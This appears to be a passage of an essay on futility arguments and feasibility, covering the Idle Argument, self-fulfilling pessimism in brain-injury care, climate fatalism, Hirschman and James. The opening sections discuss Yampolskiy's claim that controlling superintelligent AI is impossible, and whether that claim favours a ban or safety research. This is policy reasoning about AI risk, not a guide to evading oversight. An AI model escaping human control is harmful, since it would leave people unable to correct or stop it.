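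Those comparisons are all with problems that people went on to solve. Inventors also spent centuries on perpetual motion, which no amount of creativity could have achieved. Yampolskiy points out that computer scientists usually check whether a problem belongs to a known class of unsolvable ones before they invest in it, and that nobody has published a rigorous argument that the AI control problem is solvable, even in principle. The lack of such an argument is a good reason to pay some researchers to look for a proof of impossibility, but it doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable. Engineers often start work without knowing that they can succeed.

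Political philosophers similarly distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith do so in *Political Feasibility*, starting from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. According to Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, hard constraints such as logic and the laws of nature make an outcome infeasible, while soft constraints such as money, institutions, culture and other people's motivation only make success less likely.

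In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) quotes Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, who measure how feasible an outcome is by how likely people are to bring it about *given that they try*. Suppose a council has a 90% chance of finishing a levee if it tries, but only a 10% chance of trying. A forecaster should put the chance of a levee at 9%, but the levee is still highly feasible. The council can't use the 9% as an excuse, because the main obstacle is its own reluctance.

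Feasibility also changes over time. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can't hold a fluent conversation in it today but could learn to. Hamlin gives the example of a disease with no vaccine. People can't eradicate it with what they now know, but if a vaccine seems possible, their wish to eradicate the disease is a reason to fund vaccine research.

Who is acting also matters. In Silva's example, a small group of volunteers has little power to reform American healthcare, but a senator can help by voting for a bill. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* goes further and argues that philosophers should describe these limits from the point of view of the person deciding, because the concept of feasibility is supposed to guide action.

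David Wiens, who extended the theory of second best to moral principles, objects that there are hard limits behind the soft ones. Money and effort are finite, so two projects can each be feasible alone but not together. If the town has 40 units to spend, it can afford a levee for 15 or a hospital for 30, but not both. Silva replies that we should assess each project alone first and ask about combinations later. Otherwise, before saying that someone can bake a chocolate cake, we'd have to check that they could also cook everything else they like. Both sides can agree that the council should say it would rather have the hospital, instead of saying it can't afford the levee. Choosing the hospital may be right, but the town could have paid for the levee.

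### A proof that perfection is impossible

Yampolskiy tries to show that fully controlling advanced AI is mathematically impossible. If he is right, the chance of failure can't reach zero, but people might still be able to lower it from 50% to 5%. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can work out, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can still prove that many particular programs do. Yampolskiy says people can completely verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he leaves the easier cases for later work.

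He accepts that partial safety is possible but calls it insufficient when humanity could die out. If he means that any remaining risk is unacceptable, he is relying on the false premise behind the perfect solution fallacy. More plausibly, he means that even the safest version of the technology would be more dangerous than not building it. That claim compares the options and could well be true.

Suppose that careless developers would run a 50% risk of catastrophe, careful ones 10%, and a world without the technology 1%. A proof that careful developers can never eliminate the risk is a reason to consider not building the technology, but it is no reason to be careless. Some people who think advanced AI is uncontrollable do conclude that it shouldn't be built. They want governments to slow or stop its development, and researchers to concentrate on showing how dangerous it is.

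Whether they should give up safety research to campaign for a ban depends on how likely the campaign is to succeed. If the careless version goes ahead whenever the campaign fails, and the research would otherwise make developers careful, campaigning is better only if its chance of success is above 82%. If people can do both, a failed campaign leaves a risk of 10% instead of 50%.

An impossibility proof could also change what a law does. Some people want the law to require developers to prove that an AI is safe before they build it. If no such proof can exist, that requirement is a permanent ban, even if lawmakers expected somebody to find a proof within a few years.

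People who believe a problem is unsolvable may redirect their effort rather than give up. The belief leads to inaction when they also think every alternative is hopeless, for instance because no government would agree to a ban. This second belief is about what people are willing to do, so it needs its own evidence, separate from any proof about computer programs.

### The Idle Argument

One ancient argument for doing nothing doesn't depend on any facts about the problem. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a dialogue on fate from 44 BC, applies it to a sick person:

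1. If you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are not going to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either you are going to recover or you aren't.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Greeks called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would spend their whole life doing nothing. In the usual version, fate has settled the matter. Cicero notes that the argument works the same way without fate, if it has always been true that you will recover. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) observes that philosophers still discuss it.

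The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he didn't think people should lie in bed and wait. He replied that some fated events require other events. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he can't be fated to do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover, and the recovery may depend on the call.

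This refutes the first step. Even if the future is fixed, it may be fixed partly by what we do. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus had missed the real difficulty. If earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether the patient calls the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. Carneades thought some things clearly are in our power, so he denied that everything happens by fate. Philosophers still disagree about free will, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to agree before she calls the doctor. Both Chrysippus and Carneades thought she had a reason to call.

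Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, describes a fatalist argument that was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. People said that a bomb either had your number on it, meaning it would kill you, or it didn't. If it did, your precautions wouldn't work, and if it didn't, you didn't need them.

Dummett's reply concerns the word "if". Suppose a woman will go to the shelter and survive. The fatalist says that since she will survive, she will survive even if she stays in the street. Dummett lets him use "if" so loosely that this counts as true. But in that loose sense, it can also be true that if she stays in the street, a bomb will kill her. The two statements are compatible because she isn't going to stay in the street. The fatalist's statement therefore doesn't show that the shelter made no difference. He would need to show that she *would have* survived outside,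 and he has given no reason to think so.

Some invented numbers make the mistake easier to see. Suppose the risk of death in a raid is 5% in the street and 1% in a shelter, and that a shelter never kills anyone who would have lived outside. A thousand people then fall into three groups:

| What would happen | People |
|---|---|
| They survive in either place | 950 |
| They survive only in a shelter | 40 |
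| They die in either place | 10 |

The fatalist's argument holds for 960 of these people but not for the other 40. Nobody knows beforehand which group they belong to, so each person has a 4% chance of being saved by the shelter. That is well worth an uncomfortable night. "I shall be killed or I shall not" is true in both the street and the shelter, but being killed is less likely in the shelter.

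If the risk were 5% in both places, going to the shelter would be futile. But we would learn that from studying bombs and shelters, not from the fatalist's argument. Calling an action futile means claiming that the outcome is equally likely whether or not we act, which requires evidence about both cases.

### When pessimism confirms itself

In intensive care, a belief that treatment is hopeless can produce its own evidence. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with a certain brain injury would recover with full treatment, but their doctors think that almost none would. The doctors withdraw life support from 80 of the 100, without being able to tell who would have recovered. All 80 die, and 4 of the other 20 recover. The hospital's records show a recovery rate of 4%, which seems to confirm what the doctors believed.

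Suppose instead that the doctors are good at predicting which patients would recover, and only one of the 80 would have done so. The other 19 recoveries still happen, so withdrawing treatment has changed very little. It is hard to tell from the records how many of the dead could have lived, because nobody observes what would have happened if their treatment had continued.

In *Withdrawal of Support in Intracerebral Hemorrhage May Lead to Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2001), Kyra Becker and colleagues studied 87 patients with bleeding in the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. Once the researchers accounted for withdrawal of support, none of the usual warning signs, such as a deep coma, helped predict who died. But those signs may be why doctors withdrew support, so the result doesn't show that they were worthless.

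*Hospital Usage of Early Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Claude Hemphill and colleagues, 2004) compared 234 Californian hospitals using the records of 8,233 patients with bleeding in the brain. Do-not-resuscitate orders tell staff not to restart a patient's heart. In a hospital that used them 10% more often in the first 24 hours than another with similar patients, the odds of death were 13% higher. If the risk of death was 40% in the hospital that used them less, it would be about 43% in the other. Comparing hospitals reduces the bias that arises because sicker people get more of these orders, but hospitals that use them often may also differ in other ways.

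In *Early Care Limitations Independently Predict Mortality After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2007), Darin Zahuranec and colleagues followed 270 patients in a Texas community. Doctors limited the care of about a third of them within a day. Those patients died at about twice the rate of the others over the next month, even after the researchers allowed for age, depth of coma and the size of the bleed.

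All three studies suffer from confounding, which means that something else may cause both the decision to withdraw treatment and the death. For example, in *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, the patients whose treatment doctors withdrew had a median age of 67, compared with 54 for the rest, and their injuries were more severe. Researchers can adjust for age and for an injury score, but not for things doctors see at the bedside and don't record.

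A more direct test is to keep treating people. Lewis Morgenstern and colleagues did this in *Full Medical Support for Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2015), with 109 patients whose families and doctors agreed to avoid new do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days. A standard score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, and 20% did. The study had no control group, and people who agree to such a study may have better prospects. But the score was based on patients whose doctors had sometimes limited treatment, so it may have overestimated the risk of death for the reason Becker suspected.

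More recent studies examine what might have happened to patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, had it continued. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) adds that families must often make this decision within days of the injury.

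In *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) used data from 18 American trauma centres to model how likely each of 1,392 patients with brain injuries was to have life support withdrawn (Harvard Gazette, *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon*, 2024). They then matched patients who died after withdrawal with similar patients whose treatment continued. They concluded that a substantial proportion of those who died could have survived and regained at least partial independence (HealthDay, *Survival Possible for Some With TBI for Whom Treatment Was Withdrawn*, 2024).

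Among survivors in the comparison group, more than 40% had regained some independence after six months. That figure leaves out the many matched patients who died despite treatment, so it overstates what a family could expect on the first day. Matching also can't remove differences that the model doesn't include. UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026) describes a similar comparison that followed patients for two years, which matters because some people recover slowly. Its lead researcher, Shawn Eagle, says the findings support more optimism.

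In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) instead asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 people at one centre who had been unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and then died. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, perhaps after less aggressive treatment. Three or four experts discussed each case, then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

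The study's headline figure is that 63.8% of these patients had a chance of recovery. This means that at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. Other ways of counting give a less hopeful picture:

| Threshold for the chance of recovery | At least one expert thought the patient reached it | All the experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| 5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

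The typical estimate was below 1%, so the experts thought most of these patients would have died anyway. But these estimates are opinions, and the experts may share the pessimism that the study was meant to test. They also knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Experts from the hospital that treated the patients were more pessimistic than those from elsewhere.

Half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological outlook came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke up and survived took more than 91 hours to wake. Some patients who would have woken late may therefore have died before they could.

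Doctors can still sometimes predict a poor outcome. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest in which no patient recovered when any two kinds of test indicated a poor outlook. However, it also found that doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose outlook was unclear, the group that pessimism can harm most.

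Continuing treatment isn't always right, either. Elmer and colleagues counted an outcome as good if the patient was conscious, even if they depended on others for daily care. Some patients would refuse weeks of intensive care for a 1% chance of that. They should be able to refuse because of what they value, not because someone has told their family that the chance is zero. The American Heart Association's 2022 guideline on brain haemorrhage says that, for patients who haven't already asked for limits on treatment, doctors can reasonably postpone new limits until at least the second full day in hospital.

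### Does fatalism make people do less?

A doctor who withdraws treatment directly controls whether it continues. Most people have much less influence over problems such as climate change, so the effect of their beliefs is harder to measure.

Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith studied surveys from several countries in *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019). People who thought that nothing could stop climate change were less willing to pay to reduce it and less likely to have changed their behaviour. This correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the inaction. Someone who doesn't want to pay has a motive to say that paying is useless, and a third factor, such as distrust of government, could produce both the belief and the unwillingness to act.

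Experiments can separate these possibilities because the researchers decide who reads what. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave about a hundred students an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. The bleak ending increased scepticism about global warming among students who believed strongly in a just world. These students responded to a frightening message by doubting the problem rather than believing in it and giving up.

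A much larger experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the effects of climate change. It increased the sharing of information online more than any other intervention, by about 12 percentage points, but reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting.

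This is evidence that gloom can encourage easy actions and discourage harder ones, but it is weaker evidence about fatalism, since a frightening message need not imply that nothing will help. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several others also reduced it, so people may just have been tired after spending time on the intervention.

Feeling ineffective can discourage people even when they know their help works. In *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015), Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga told people about a child they could help. Those who also learned about other children they couldn't help expected to feel less good about helping the first child, though that child would have benefited just as much. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people placed less value on aid that would save 4,500 refugees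 when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000.

These experiments come closest to the perfect solution fallacy, because people find what they can do less appealing when much of the problem would remain. But Västfjäll and his colleagues mostly measured feelings, and people can feel less satisfied and still give.

Another kind of pessimism is about other people's willingness to help. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). In the survey, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. In a separate experiment with about 8,000 Americans, the same researchers found that correcting these underestimates made people more willing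 to give money to a climate charity.

That result is the clearest sign here that a mistaken belief can reduce effort, since behaviour changed when the researchers changed the belief. It concerns the fourth meaning of "cannot", that nobody is willing, and doesn't show how much people would do if they came to believe climate change was technically easier to solve. They might work harder, or they might leave the work to engineers.

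### Hirschman on futility

The economist Albert Hirschman found claims of futility throughout two centuries of political argument. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he describes three arguments people have made against reforms: that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), that it will have no effect (futility), or that it will endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy).

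Alexis de Tocqueville argued that the French Revolution had changed less than people thought, because the monarchy had already begun many of the changes. Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would rule whether or not ordinary people could vote. Later critics of the welfare state said its benefits went mostly to the middle class rather than the poor.

Hirschman thought that people often make such claims too early. Mosca and Pareto were writing when many countries had only recently extended the vote, and voters and governments can learn from their first failures. Hirschman also noticed that critics combine claims of futility with claims of perversity, although the two conflict. A levee that makes floods worse has had an effect, so a critic who says both that it will do nothing and that it will worsen floods has to choose, or explain which result is more likely.

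But a familiar argument can still be correct, so Hirschman's work is a reason to check futility claims rather than dismiss them. Some welfare programmes do fail to reach the poor, and economists can find out which by tracing where the money goes.

Hirschman also criticised reformers in the same way. They argue that disaster is imminent and only immediate reform can prevent it, which can be just as formulaic as the claim that reform is futile. "Inaction is dangerous" is true in the flood town, but it supports the levee, the move and a levee that will collapse at the first high water equally well. He concluded that both acting and not acting have risks, and that nobody knows either set of risks as surely as the people warning of them suggest.

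### Belief that helps bring success

If pessimism can confirm itself, perhaps optimism can too. William James defended this idea in *The Will to Believe* (1897). He imagines a climber who can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap. The climber will jump well if he trusts himself, but if he hesitates, he may jump badly and fall. James thought that in such cases a person has the right to believe in success before there is enough evidence for it, because believing in it makes it more likely.

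The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an old ship and sends passengers out on it. His confidence has no effect on whether the ship stays afloat, and the passengers die when it sinks.

James's climber is different because his confidence affects his chances. Suppose he has an 80% chance if he is confident and a 50% chance if he isn't. He would be right to believe either number, so he can choose the more useful belief without ignoring any evidence. But he would be wrong to believe that he can't fail, and that belief could be dangerous if he had a rope and could wait for rescuers. If the gap is so wide that confidence raises his chance only from 1% to 2%, being confident helps him very little.

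In another of James's examples, a few bandits can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists and doesn't expect the others to support him. If every passenger believed the others would rise up with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. Like the people Andre and his colleagues surveyed, the passengers only need to find out that others are willing, which doesn't require believing anything false. Pledges could help, like those the bridge's organisers collected before taking anyone's money.

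People can also keep working without being confident of success. The council can build a levee well even if it thinks the levee has only a modest chance of holding, as long as its engineers work carefully whatever the odds. James's argument applies mostly when doubt itself makes people perform worse.

### When to give up

Few long projects go smoothly, so anyone who quits at the first sign of failure will finish very little. In *Grit* (2019), the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul ask whether it can be rational to persevere when setbacks are evidence that we will fail. They argue that people who take this evidence seriously can still reasonably differ in how much of it they need before they lose confidence, and that someone with a difficult goal may have good reason to need more. They think grit is sometimes rational but often isn't, depending partly on the circumstances a person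 usually faces.

A hypothetical research project shows how a team can be patient and still respond to evidence. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution it could find. If such a solution exists, each year of work has a 20% chance of finding it. A year of work costs 1 unit and a solution is worth 50, so the team should continue as long as its chance of success in the coming year is above 2%.

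| Years of failure so far | Chance that there is a solution the team can find | Chance of finding it next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

The team should stop after ten failed years because another year is no longer worth the cost. It hasn't proved that the problem can't be solved, and still thinks there is about a 10% chance that it can be. The 10 units the team has already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because it can't recover them either way.

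A more hopeful team that began with 70% confidence would stop after fourteen years. So would the original team if a solution were worth twice as much. Both can be reasonable, and Morton and Paul have this kind of difference in mind. But neither team could justify fifty years of failure on these figures. People who can't afford the yearly cost may have to stop much earlier, even if they read the evidence the same way.

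A team can stop one project without giving up on the problem. It might try another method next, or come back if someone else makes a discovery that raises the odds of success.

The calculation assumes that a year without a solution produces nothing, which is true of half a bridge but not of most partial measures. If the council strengthens its levee each year and the expected damage keeps falling by more than the work costs, ten years of work have been worthwhile even if protection is still incomplete. The council should stop when the next improvement would cost more than it saves, however much risk remains.
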